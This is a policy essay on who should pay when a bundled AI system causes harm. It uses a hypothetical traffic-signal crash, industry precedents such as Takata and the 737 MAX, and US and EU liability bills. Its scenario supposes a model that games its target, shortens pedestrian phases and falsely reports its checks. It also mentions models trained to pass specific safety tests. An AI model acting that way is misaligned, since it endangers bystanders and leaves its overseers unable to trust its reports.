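If courts judge care mainly from documents, a developer can spend money on documents instead of safety. Suppose €100,000 buys a file of policies and test summaries that does nothing to prevent a crash. If the file would persuade courts in more than about three cases in four that the developer was careful, buying it is cheaper than doing the alignment work. Strict liability is better in this respect, because the developer pays after a crash however good its file is.

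Paperwork can still help investigators after a crash, and writing down a test plan can expose gaps in it. It becomes a problem when a court treats the document alone as proof of care, which is more likely if the court has no other way to judge the work.

Fault-based rules can also discourage a developer from looking for problems, because a developer that never ran a test can say it didn't know about the flaw. Suppose fixing a flaw would cost €0.5 million, and leaving it in would create an expected liability of €1.56 million if a court found the developer careless. Not testing is then cheaper than finding and fixing the flaw if courts would find a developer that didn't test careless in fewer than about a third of cases. Courts can reduce this incentive by treating the failure to run an obvious test as careless in itself.

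Strict liability gives a developer more reason to test, since it pays whether or not it knew of the defect. But the developer may still want to keep the results from anyone who could use them to prove a defect. If the members of a consortium can recover damages from one another based on fault, each has another reason for secrecy, because its test results may help another member blame it after a crash. The developer could then withhold information the application company needs to design a safeguard. The members could agree in advance that a firm that promptly reports a flaw will bear a smaller share of the damages if the others fail to act on the report, but this wouldn't stop injured bystanders from using the same report against the developer.

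### Harms too large for any firm to pay

Some people fear that more capable AI could cause far more harm than a €12 million crash. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing €500 billion of harm, and €100 million of alignment work would halve that chance, saving €250 million a year on average. A developer worth €50 billion can't lose more than €50 billion, so the work would save it only €25 million a year on average. Liability can therefore give even a very rich company too little reason to do the work, as it does for the developer with €3 million.

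Joint liability would also put other members' assets at risk. If a hardware supplier worth €150 billion were also liable, the two companies together could lose €200 billion and would gain €100 million from the alignment work, barely enough to cover its cost. They would still have to agree on who pays, and the hardware supplier would have to trust the developer to do the work properly.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) notes that earlier research on AI liability had largely ignored losses of this size. It argues that developers should bear more liability as models become more autonomous, because the firms that operate the models can then do less to prevent harm. The argument is fairly convincing on who controls the risk, but shifting liability to developers doesn't give them more assets to pay damages.

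Shavell's analysis of firms that can't pay suggests direct safety rules as another remedy. A rule that requires certain alignment work before release applies to a developer regardless of its assets, and criminal penalties can deter managers who know that their company would go bankrupt before paying in full. Safety rules don't make a firm pay for the harm its systems still cause, so it may still release too many risky systems. The regulator must also know what to require, and judging alignment work before release is at least as hard as judging it in court after a crash.

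## What other industries show about liability for suppliers

In theory, a supplier that faces more liability may take more care, raise its prices or stop selling to risky customers. Medical implants provide the best evidence on whether suppliers stop selling to such customers. The Takata airbag and Boeing 737 MAX cases show who paid when a supplier went bankrupt and when a failure involved several firms' work, but as single cases they are weaker evidence about incentives.

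### The lawsuits over jaw implants

Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants in the 1980s. Surgeons then began to notice that the implants were breaking up and damaging bone, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied a polymer for the implants. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, report 651 lawsuits in more than 40 states. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from all the implants.

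DuPont won every case that went to trial. American law already protected suppliers of sound components, and DuPont had told implant makers to rely on their own medical judgement. But the litigation took ten years and cost DuPont more than $40 million, or over $60,000 per lawsuit.

DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992, amid similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared being sued. Many of the others demanded indemnities and proof that the buyer had enough insurance and assets to honour them.

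Leaving the implant market cost these suppliers almost nothing. For every dollar of polymer they sold for implants, they sold about $20,000 worth to other industries. A supplier in that position has little reason to study its implant customers' products or negotiate a higher price with each customer.

### Innovation before and after 1990

Galasso and Luo tested whether the suppliers' withdrawal reduced innovation. They sorted 46,645 American medical device patents, filed from 1985 to 1995, into 2,696 narrow technical categories. They compared the categories in which at least 80 percent of patents concerned implants with the rest. They left out jaw and breast implants because patients' fears and lawsuits against the device makers could explain a fall in innovation there.

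If the gap between the two groups had stayed the same after 1990, an average implant category would have produced 1.54 patents a year. It produced 0.56 fewer, a 36 percent reduction. The lawsuits targeted suppliers, but innovation fell among their customers. Patenting of the affected polymers didn't fall, even at DuPont, because suppliers still had customers in other industries.

Two checks make it less likely that weaker demand for implants produced this pattern. Hospital records showed no significant drop in implant procedures. Patenting by American implant makers also fell relative to patenting by foreign makers, which sold to many of the same patients but could more easily buy materials outside the United States.

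Patents don't measure safety, though, and some of the implants that nobody developed might have injured people. Galasso and Luo estimate the lost benefits from the undeveloped devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but they call the calculation illustrative, and it doesn't fully count the injuries avoided.

The result also seems unusual. Galasso and Luo cite a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore, which found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs also spent more on research. Liability may encourage firms to look for safer designs. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo's later study of lawsuits against device makers themselves, found that the sued firms and others in the same device category introduced fewer new products, but their patenting didn't slow.

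Galasso and Luo think liability is most likely to reduce innovation when a large supplier serves many markets, its customers are small enough to go bankrupt, and the risk is hard to estimate. They say this could happen with general-purpose inputs such as chips, and that AI start-ups are among the customers it could hurt.

### The exemption of 1998

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. Under the U.S. Code's *Liability of biomaterials suppliers* (2023), a supplier of materials or components for an implant is generally liable only if it also made or sold the implant, or if what it supplied didn't meet the contract's requirements.

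This resembles the existing protection for component suppliers, but the Act also lets a supplier ask for dismissal before it has spent years defending itself. DuPont had lacked that protection. According to Galasso and Luo, suppliers invoked the Act five times in its first 18 years and won each time.

Implant patenting recovered within four or five years of the Act. The evidence that the Act caused the recovery is weaker than the evidence on what caused the earlier fall, because implant makers had also been looking for other materials and offering suppliers better indemnities. Patenting didn't rise above its old level relative to other devices, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost rather than postponed.

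The exemption may also leave patients with nobody to sue if an implant maker goes bankrupt, as Vitek did. Galasso and Luo describe the exemption as covering only suppliers that stay out of designing, testing and producing the implant. A supplier that wants to be sure of its protection therefore has a reason not to help with safety testing. The American rule on participation creates the same problem.

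### Why chips are more like polymers than models are

Chipmakers are in a fairly similar position to DuPont with its polymer. They also sell to many industries, and traffic signals probably bring in a tiny part of their revenue. If hardware suppliers had to spend years in court defending chips that weren't defective, some might well refuse to sell them for traffic control.

A model is a much poorer match because it determines how the lights behave, and a developer that hosts it can change it after the sale. Developers also get a far larger share of their income from application companies than DuPont got from implants, so they are unlikely to stop supplying these customers altogether, though they might refuse the riskiest uses.

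The Act's condition about contract requirements would also work badly for models. If Congress passed the same exemption for AI components, the hardware supplier in variant 1 of the traffic-signal case would still be liable, because a chip that makes silent arithmetic errors doesn't meet its specification. In variant 2, the developer would be liable only if its contract had promised something like honest reporting of checks.

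Even with such a promise, the parties would have to agree on how to test it. A laboratory can measure a polymer's strength or purity by an accepted method, but there is no settled standard for testing alignment. A developer could therefore write a specification that covers only speed and accuracy, meet it, and owe nothing for a model that games its target. An update could also make a hosted model stop meeting the specification, so the contract would have to cover every later version.

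### Takata's airbags

The Japanese company Takata supplied airbag inflators to most of the world's large carmakers. Heat and humidity could degrade the chemical inside and make the inflator burst, spraying metal into the car. Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026) reports at least 28 deaths and more than 400 injuries in the United States since 2009. Carmakers have recalled over 100 million vehicles worldwide.

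Takata admitted that it gave carmakers false test data on its airbag inflators from 2000 to 2015, and that its executives kept withholding the true results after inflators began killing people. It pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2017. The sentence included $850 million for the carmakers, $125 million for injured people and a $25 million fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Takata Corporation Pleads Guilty, Sentenced to Pay $1 Billion in Criminal Penalties*. The fine could have reached $1.5 billion, but the judge said that this would probably put the company out of business and wouldn't help victims get paid (WNYC's *Takata Pleads Guilty In Air Bag Scheme*). Takata's lack of money therefore limited the criminal penalty as well as civil liability.

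Takata filed for bankruptcy in June 2017. Creditors claimed $33 billion, about 50 times the company's cash and securities, according to Gardner Business Media's *Creditors Seek $33 Billion from Bankrupt Takata*. Carmakers alone lost more than $15 billion, according to court papers cited in the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Takata Cleared to Poll Creditors on Bankruptcy Payout Plan*. The $850 million in restitution would cover less than 6 percent of those losses.

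The carmakers had to bear most of the rest, and they had other costs too:

- They replace the inflators free of charge.
- Eight of them had agreed by December 2025 to pay car owners a combined $1.5 billion, according to Podhurst Orseck, the law firm leading the owners' case.
- They agreed to add up to $130 million to the bankruptcy settlement for injured people, who could still sue most carmakers. Honda instead set up a trust to compensate people injured in its cars in full (Business Insurance's *Automakers to provide up to $130M for Takata's US settlement*).
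- They partly financed Takata's restructuring, because they needed it to keep making replacement inflators (Carrier Management (2017)).

The carmakers argued that they weren't at fault because Takata had lied to them. An application company is in roughly the same position if its model developer hides bad test results. The company has to pay the bystanders, and although it has a strong claim against the developer for that money, it recovers very little if the developer is bankrupt. It may also have to keep the developer in business, because nobody else can repair the model.

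Takata also shows the limits of relying on the integrator to police its suppliers. The carmakers had a lot to lose from bad inflators, but this didn't protect drivers while Takata was falsifying its test data. Liability gives an integrator a reason to check its suppliers' parts, but the integrator still needs its own tests to do so.

Inflators are easier to test than models. In November 2026 Honda and Toyota recalled 1.6 million more vehicles after testing and computer simulations showed early signs of risk, before any of those vehicles' inflators had burst. An application company has no equally dependable way to predict when a model will start misreporting its checks. But a hosted model is far easier to replace than an inflator. About 225,000 vehicles from the carmaker FCA still needed Takata repairs in February 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require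 Recall Completion* (2026). A developer could withdraw a hosted model from every junction in a day, although a hurried replacement could introduce a new fault at all of them just as quickly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killed 346 people. In both, bad data from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control (WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*).

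On the 737 MAX, Rosemount Aerospace made the sensor, its parent company Rockwell Collins supplied the software, and Boeing decided how the two would work together. The sensor in the Ethiopian crash may have failed because a bird hit it. AviationPros' *Boeing accepts sole responsibility for 737 MAX crashes* explains that the software followed Boeing's specification. But that specification relied on one sensor and let the software act repeatedly with more force than pilots could easily resist.

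In November 2021 Boeing reached an agreement with nearly all the families of the Ethiopian crash's victims, accepting liability for all their proven compensatory damages. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Agreed Order on Joint Motion to Approve Stipulation* (2021) dismissed those families' claims against both suppliers. In return, the families gave up punitive damages and the right to gather more evidence about who was at fault. No court decided whether the suppliers would have been liable, so the case is weak evidence of how the law treats component suppliers.

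The result helped the families get compensation, since they no longer had to prove which layer failed, but it limited what others could learn from the lawsuit. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, whose great-niece died in the crash, pointed out that Boeing's insurers would pay the compensation, whereas Boeing would have had to pay punitive damages itself.

Damages were probably not Boeing's largest cost. Most families settled for confidential amounts, but La Télé's *Crash d'un 737 MAX* (2026) reports three jury awards of $28.45 million, $49.5 million and $29 million. Even if the families of all 346 victims received the average of these, the total would be about $12 billion. By November 2021, the crashes had cost Boeing about $20 billion, according to Insurance Journal, and much of that presumably came from the grounding of the aircraft. Boeing has since corrected the design, but it had to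 do so to get the plane flying again, so the correction is weak evidence of the effect of liability.

Of the bundled AI variants, the 737 MAX most resembles variant 4, the untested combination. It also partly resembles variant 1, because a better design would have caught one part's bad data. But Boeing specified in detail what the software should do. An application company that buys a general-purpose model gets behaviour the developer has already trained into it, and can't simply ask for a different specification. Boeing could also survive a $20 billion loss, while the €12 million crash would bankrupt many application companies.

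Aviation also has a regulator that must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) still blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" by that regulator, along with Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness. If certification could miss this flaw despite decades of experience testing aircraft, an alignment certificate would deserve even less trust for now.

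### Studies that measured safety

Small aircraft provide a more direct test of whether liability makes products safer. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 freed makers of small planes from most liability once a plane was 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used this cut-off to compare accidents before and after makers were freed from liability, and found that the chance of an accident fell by roughly 14 percent. They attribute the drop to owners and pilots taking more care once they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay.

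This result counts against the assumption that more liability for manufacturers always means more safety. But the study mainly measures how users respond, because an 18-year-old plane has already been designed and ending liability could hardly make that design worse. The study can't show whether manufacturers would design less safe planes if they knew from the start that they would never be liable.

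The comparison with the traffic system is also limited because pilots risk their own lives, whereas the city would be putting pedestrians at risk. If the law freed the model developer from liability, the city would have less reason than a pilot to become more careful. It would respond in the same way only if it expected to pay for pedestrians' injuries. A developer that still hosts its model can also keep making it safer, so ending its liability could discourage safety work that no maker of an old plane was doing.

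Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, found the opposite effect in hospitals. Five American states limited damages for pain and suffering in medical malpractice cases between 2003 and 2005. Rates of avoidable complications in their hospitals then gradually rose relative to rates in states that made no such change. Doctors and hospitals decide every day how much care to take, so liability could still influence those decisions.

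The two results are consistent if liability works best when it falls on whoever can still reduce the risk. It would then work much better on a developer that still hosts its model than on one that has handed over the weights. But this is an inference from studies of planes and hospitals, and neither study involved a supplier whose product keeps changing.

### Evidence on alignment spending

Research on AI liability has produced more predictions than measurements. Tsoy's 2026 analysis of safety investment is a mathematical model, and the mock-juror experiment measured how people assign blame, not how companies respond. Neither measured how much a developer spends on alignment before and after a change in liability, and nobody may have measured this yet.

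Such a study would be difficult. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could count the same work as alignment or as ordinary product development. Spending on paperwork would also distort the figures. Researchers could instead run the same safety tests on models from before and after the change, but developers might train their models to pass those particular tests.

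Comparing countries wouldn't solve the problem either, because a developer usually trains one model for all of them. Researchers therefore learn less than they normally would when EU member states adopt the new Product Liability Directive at different times. Galasso and Luo describe related work by Helland and colleagues (2018) on American drug companies, which had to set the same prices across states. When a small state moved liability from doctors to drug companies, the companies had little reason to change a national price, while doctors had less reason to be cautious. Helland and colleagues argue that sales of a risky drug could therefore rise. Similarly, a small country that made developers more liable might have no visible effect on how they train their models, but could make local application companies less careful.

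## Proposals on which layer should answer

In autumn 2026, people who disagreed about new safety rules for AI largely agreed that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, prefer lawsuits under existing law to new rules, while Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wants both. Eastland (2026) explains in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that this leaves open whether the company that designed the model or whoever put it to use pays when an agent causes harm.

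In a bundled system, the integrator and the hardware supplier could also be made to pay for the harm. Lawmakers and scholars have suggested at least six ways to assign liability, some of them drawn from the fields of nuclear power and self-driving cars.

### The integrator pays first

The application company, as integrator, could pay the bystanders the whole €12 million and then recover the other firms' shares from them. The bystanders would need to sue only one company and wouldn't have to find out which layer failed. This works especially well in variant 4, where nobody tested the compressed model on the actual chips, because the application company was best placed to test them together.

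The EU's Product Liability Directive comes closest to this approach, although it also lets the bystanders sue the maker of a defective component.

The main objection to holding the application company liable is that it may be the poorest member of the consortium, and its suppliers' liability caps can leave it with nearly all of the loss. The developer then has little reason to pay for alignment work. Supporters can reply that the law could require insurance before the sale and stop contracts from excluding fault-based recourse against suppliers. The rule looks quite attractive with both additions, but the Directive has neither.

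### The model developer pays for misaligned behaviour

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that American courts treat training and releasing advanced models as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that already includes blasting with explosives. A company that carries on such an activity is strictly liable for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, so an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness or a defect.

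The developer is usually the only firm that can change how a model was trained, and under this rule courts don't have to decide whether the developer's alignment work was good enough. In variant 2, where the model cut the pedestrian phases and falsely reported its checks, the bystanders wouldn't have to prove that there was a safer way to train it.

Weil also wants developers to pay for the risk of disasters too large for any company to compensate. Courts would add punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal such a risk. Suppose the flaw behind the €12 million crash also carried a one in 10,000 chance of a €500 billion disaster, and the crash is the only case likely to reach court. The expected cost of the disaster is €50 million, so the developer would pay that amount in punitive damages on top of the €12 million, or €62 million in total.

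The extra damages make the developer pay while it still has money, which ordinary liability can't do. But a jury would have to estimate the chance of an event that never happened, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of a thousand. If the chance were one in ten million, the extra damages would be only €50,000.

Another legal obstacle is that the Third Restatement doesn't count an activity as abnormally dangerous if it is in common usage, and AI is now widely used. Supporters can answer that very few companies train advanced models, just as few companies blast rock for the roads that everybody drives on. It is less clear that training a model for general office work creates the high risk of physical harm that the definition also requires.

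In a bundle, the parties would also argue about what counts as misaligned. The developer in variant 2 would blame the traffic target that the application company chose. A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, offers one way to separate misalignment from the choice of target. Broadly, it would make a developer strictly liable to people who weren't using the model if the model did something that would be a tort or a crime for a human. This would apply only if neither the user nor a firm that adapted the model intended or could have anticipated what it did. The false report would probably qualify, but the shorter pedestrian phases might not, because a traffic engineer could have anticipated them. That division seems roughly right, though the bystanders could face two firms that blame each other.

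At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also said that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already support civil claims.

A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, writes that it aims to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Tort law already lets third parties such as the bystanders sue a developer they have no contract with, so they would benefit most if the final bill made it easier to prove what the model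 did or removed the need to prove carelessness.

### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed American bill, the Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), also places primary liability on the developer. Under the bill, which the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced with Hawley, a developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and breaking an express promise about its product. It would be strictly liable for a defective product that is unreasonably dangerous.

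The bill covers more kinds of harm than the EU Directive, including financial injury. If the crash closed the junction for a week, the owner of the corner shop could try to recover lost sales, but only if the owner was a person rather than a company, because the bill lets only individuals and attorneys general sue.

Its definition of "design" matters most for alignment. It includes training, testing and fine-tuning, and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear" in the product. If a model gamed a target, its developer would therefore struggle to argue that, because nobody intended the behavior, it wasn't part of the design.

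However, someone suing over a defective design would generally have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The developer could still argue that no known training method would have prevented the behaviour. The bill lists strict liability as a separate claim and doesn't clearly apply this requirement to it. Lawyers would surely argue over whether bystanders could avoid it by choosing that claim.

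Under the bill, a deployer such as the city would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Otherwise a court would dismiss the claim against the city, as long as the developer was part of the lawsuit and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the city could owe everything the developer would have owed, though it would have a right to claim the money back.

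This protects bystanders and gives cities a reason to buy from companies that can pay damages. It could also leave a small town with a €12 million bill for harm caused by a system it bought in good faith and used correctly. The town could protect itself by requiring insurance before it signs, but only if it knew about the risk.

The bill is less suited to bundled systems. It defines a developer as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, so both the model developer and the application company would qualify. The bill has rules for dividing a loss between a developer and a deployer, but none for dividing it between two developers. The rule on developers and deployers is also confusing, because it makes each "jointly and severally liable" only for the portion of harm that its own conduct caused, although the term normally means liability for the whole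 loss.

The effect on liability caps is also uncertain. Developers could no longer use contracts with deployers to limit their liability unreasonably. If the application company counts as a deployer because it operates the model for the city's use, the developer's €300,000 cap might fail. If it counts only as another developer, that ban wouldn't apply, though a separate ban on such limits in "terms and conditions" might.

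According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the sponsors argue that the bill gives companies a reason to build safe systems without prescribing how. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that it would set back American AI and the economy. That is possible, but the evidence from medical implants may not apply to model developers, who have much more to lose by leaving a market than the implant suppliers did.

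A narrower objection, and one that is harder to answer, is that the bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it became law even if the harm happened earlier. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* describes this as a possible fairness and due process problem. Applying the bill to past harm would compensate more people, but it can't make a model that a company has already trained and sold any safer.

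### Professional users pay and developers get protection

The *RISE Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill proposed by Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis, would make developers immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or an engineer, uses the product to serve a client. The professional would remain responsible for checking the output.

To get this immunity, a developer would have to do the following:

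- publish a model card that describes the training data, tests, intended uses and limitations;
- publish the model specification, meaning the instructions and guiding documents that shape the model's behaviour, with redactions only for trade secrets unrelated to safety;
- give professionals clear documentation of known limitations and failure modes.

*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from Senator Cynthia Lummis's office, argues that the disclosures would help professionals choose their tools. Professionals also know their clients' situations, which developers don't. The disclosure conditions would also give application companies information they currently struggle to get. For example, the EU AI Act's minimum list of information for these companies includes very little about alignment.

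The problem is that a careless developer could still be immune, because the bill makes exceptions only for recklessness and wilful misconduct. A doctor can check a suggested diagnosis against the patient's symptoms, but not whether the developer trained the model carefully.

Lummis's bill partly deals with this by requiring developers to update their documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure mode. A developer that missed the deadline would lose its immunity for harm that the missing update caused. But the duty to disclose a failure mode starts only when the developer discovers it, so a developer that doesn't look for failures has less to disclose.

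The immunity probably wouldn't apply to the traffic-signal crash, because the agent set the lights itself and no professional exercised judgement over each decision. It might apply if the city hired a consulting engineer who used the model to draw up the signal timings and then approved them. The bill appears to protect the developer against claims by anyone, including bystanders who never hired the engineer. Those bystanders would have to recover from the engineer, the city or another firm.

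The bill defines a developer broadly enough to include a company that sells an AI product under its own name without having built the underlying technology. The application company might therefore get the same immunity as the model developer, which would leave bystanders with even fewer firms to sue.

### Developers and deployers answer together

A model's behaviour depends on both its training and its use, so many proposals would hold both the developer and the application company responsible. In a report for Mozilla, the legal scholar Beatriz Botero Arcila recommends that firms along the value chain share liability when a claimant can show they were at fault. Courts would ease or shift the burden of proof and give injured people better access to evidence. Stricter liability would apply in some cases.

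In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed a stricter version that would have made operators of high-risk AI strictly liable for death or injury, up to €2 million, and required them to carry insurance. Operators included "backend operators", firms that continuously define a system's features and provide essential support for it. A developer that hosts its model could well have qualified, but one that only supplied the weights probably wouldn't have. The proposal matched liability to control quite closely, but its cap was far too low for a €12 million crash.

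In the United States, Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of the Trump America AI Act would impose a duty of care on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes this as a move towards product liability.

The usual objection to shared liability is that each firm expects the others to act. The numerical example supports this objection, since none of the three firms paid for safety work when they split the loss equally. Sharing works better if firms can recover money from whichever firm was careless, as Botero Arcila's emphasis on fault would allow. Courts would still find it difficult to judge alignment work.

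Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy want to combine responsibility for both sides with criminal penalties. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, it sets different standards for the two:

- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
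- A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.

The developer's standard is close to negligence, which is easier to prove than recklessness. Before the senators announced the bill, Hawley had described it as covering reckless design by AI firms and reckless deployment by users, according to Roll Call. Proving recklessness would require showing that the developer knowingly ignored a serious risk, and a developer that had run few tests could more easily deny knowing about the risk.

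Existing hacking law generally requires intent, which is hard to apply when no person meant the agent to break in. The bill would help with that problem, but it wouldn't help the bystanders at the junction, because the agent had the city's permission to control the lights.

### One insured party pays

Channelling, which is standard in nuclear law, directs all claims to one party and frees the others from liability. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, only the operator of a nuclear plant is liable to victims, who don't have to prove fault. The operator must have insurance or another guarantee, and it can recover from a supplier only if their contract expressly allows this. Japan has a similar rule. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, thousands of people sued the reactor suppliers, and a Tokyo court dismissed their claims in 2016.

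Under channelling, victims know whom to sue, and insurance is available to pay them. Channelling also avoids paying several times to insure the same accident. Without it, the reactor maker, the builder and the maker of each valve might all buy cover for a meltdown. In the traffic case, three firms might each insure against the same €12 million crash.

The approach also keeps suppliers in the market. India's 2010 nuclear liability law departed from the usual model by letting the operator recover from suppliers of defective equipment. American and French companies built no reactors there in the following decade, although their reactors' high cost was also a problem.

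If the law freed model developers from liability, as nuclear law frees suppliers, they would lose their financial reason to prevent misaligned behaviour unless a contract or a regulator gave them another. Nuclear regulators can inspect a supplier's welds and test its valves, but no regulator can yet inspect a model's alignment nearly as well. Copying nuclear law would therefore remove liability before there was a reliable replacement.

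British law on automated driving avoids most of this problem. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then claim against anyone else liable to the victim, such as the vehicle's manufacturer.

In the traffic-signal case, the application company's insurer would pay the bystanders the €12 million and then try to recover it from the developer or the chipmaker. An insurer can afford experts and may see the same failure in several cities, so it has a better chance than an injured cyclist of tracing the cause.

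The wording of the British recourse rule would also help insurers with contractual liability caps. The insurer's claim depends on what the supplier would have owed the victim, so a €300,000 cap in the supplier's contract with the application company shouldn't reduce it. But the insurer would still have to show that the supplier was liable under ordinary law, which could be difficult when a misaligned model caused the harm.

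The remaining objection is that insurers could face €600 million in claims at once if one flaw caused crashes in fifty cities. Britain already had compulsory motor insurance and decades of accident data when it passed the 2018 Act. A government that wanted the same arrangement for AI would probably have to start with a few well-understood uses, possibly including traffic control.

### A common fund pays

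A compensation fund would pay victims directly with money collected from the industry. Olivia Erdélyi and Gábor Erdélyi proposed one for AI in 2020 to get around the uncertainty over who is liable. The European Parliament had already asked the Commission in 2017 to consider a fund for harm caused by robots.

The United States has compensated people injured by certain vaccines in this way since 1988. The fund's money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. People normally have to claim from the fund before they can sue the manufacturer. Congress created the programme after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market.

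A fund can pay even when investigators never find the cause, when every firm is insolvent, or when an open-weight model has no identifiable supplier. It is the only one of the six proposals that would reliably pay in all three cases.

But pooling losses can badly weaken the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose 1,000 consortia with systems like the city's each pay an equal share of the total losses. A consortium that stops all its safety work saves €0.9 million a year and raises its chance of a crash from 3 to 20 percent. Expected losses rise by €2.04 million, but the consortium's own contribution rises by only €2,040.

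Supporters can reply that the fund could charge riskier firms more, or pay victims first and then sue whichever firm was at fault. Both would help, but charging by risk requires somebody to measure alignment. Suing would again require tracing the cause of the harm, though victims wouldn't have to wait for the result.

Under American nuclear law, if damage from one reactor exceeds that plant's own insurance, every reactor operator has to contribute to a shared fund, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor. This gives each operator a reason to monitor safety at its competitors' plants. A similar arrangement might suit AI harms too large for one developer to pay for, because the developers of the most capable models are also few in number and have the expertise to judge each other's work. However, they would have to share test results with competitors.

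### Europe's withdrawn directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, alongside the new product liability rules. The injured person would still have had to prove that somebody was at fault, such as a provider that skipped a test the AI Act required, and that the AI's output caused the harm. To help with this, courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. They could also have presumed that a firm's fault caused the harmful output, if this was reasonably likely.

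The proposal mainly concerned providers and deployers. It wouldn't have created a new kind of liability, because national law would still have decided which losses could be compensated.

The Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. This made fairly little difference to physically injured bystanders, since the Product Liability Directive already gives them access to evidence and some presumptions. The withdrawal matters more to people and companies outside that directive's scope. If an AI agent exposes a business's confidential data, for example, the business can't use the product rules and has to rely on fault rules that vary among the 27 member states.

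On 22 October 2026, the European Parliament argued over whether to revive the directive. As Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called its withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared faulty AI to an exploding phone charger and asked for a liability act that would also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the AI Act's recent amendments, replied that the Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.

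The Commission broadly agrees with Kokalari. Henna Virkkunen, who leads its technology policy, repeatedly described the AI Act as sufficient at a summit in Dublin that month. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) includes an interview with Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit. Uuk listed Axel Voss, a centre-right German member of the European Parliament, among those who see gaps in the law, so the dispute doesn't follow party lines exactly.

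Kokalari's argument works better for prevention than for compensation. The AI Act can make a developer test its model, but fines under it go to public funds rather than to injured people. Van Sparrentak's request to cover testing addresses a gap, since the Product Liability Directive applies only once a product is on the market or in service. Simply reviving the 2022 text would help with some other gaps, but injured people would still have to prove fault.

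### Hardware suppliers and where the proposals stand

Senate negotiators are also discussing a federal duty of care for developers of the most capable models. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), companies would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks in September.

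That draft would also override state AI laws. If it overrode ordinary state tort law too, the bystanders could lose claims they have today. A clause preserving those claims would prevent this and would matter more to them than a duty aimed at biological or nuclear catastrophes.

| Proposal | Who would answer | Standard | Hardware suppliers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developer, with the deployer as backup | Reasonable care, and strict liability for defects | Chips alone are not covered products | Introduced in September 2025 |
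| RISE Act | Professional user, with immunity for developers | Immunity unless the developer was reckless or acted wilfully | Not named | Introduced in June 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents | Reasonable safeguards for developers, knowledge for operators | Not named | Announced in October 2026 |
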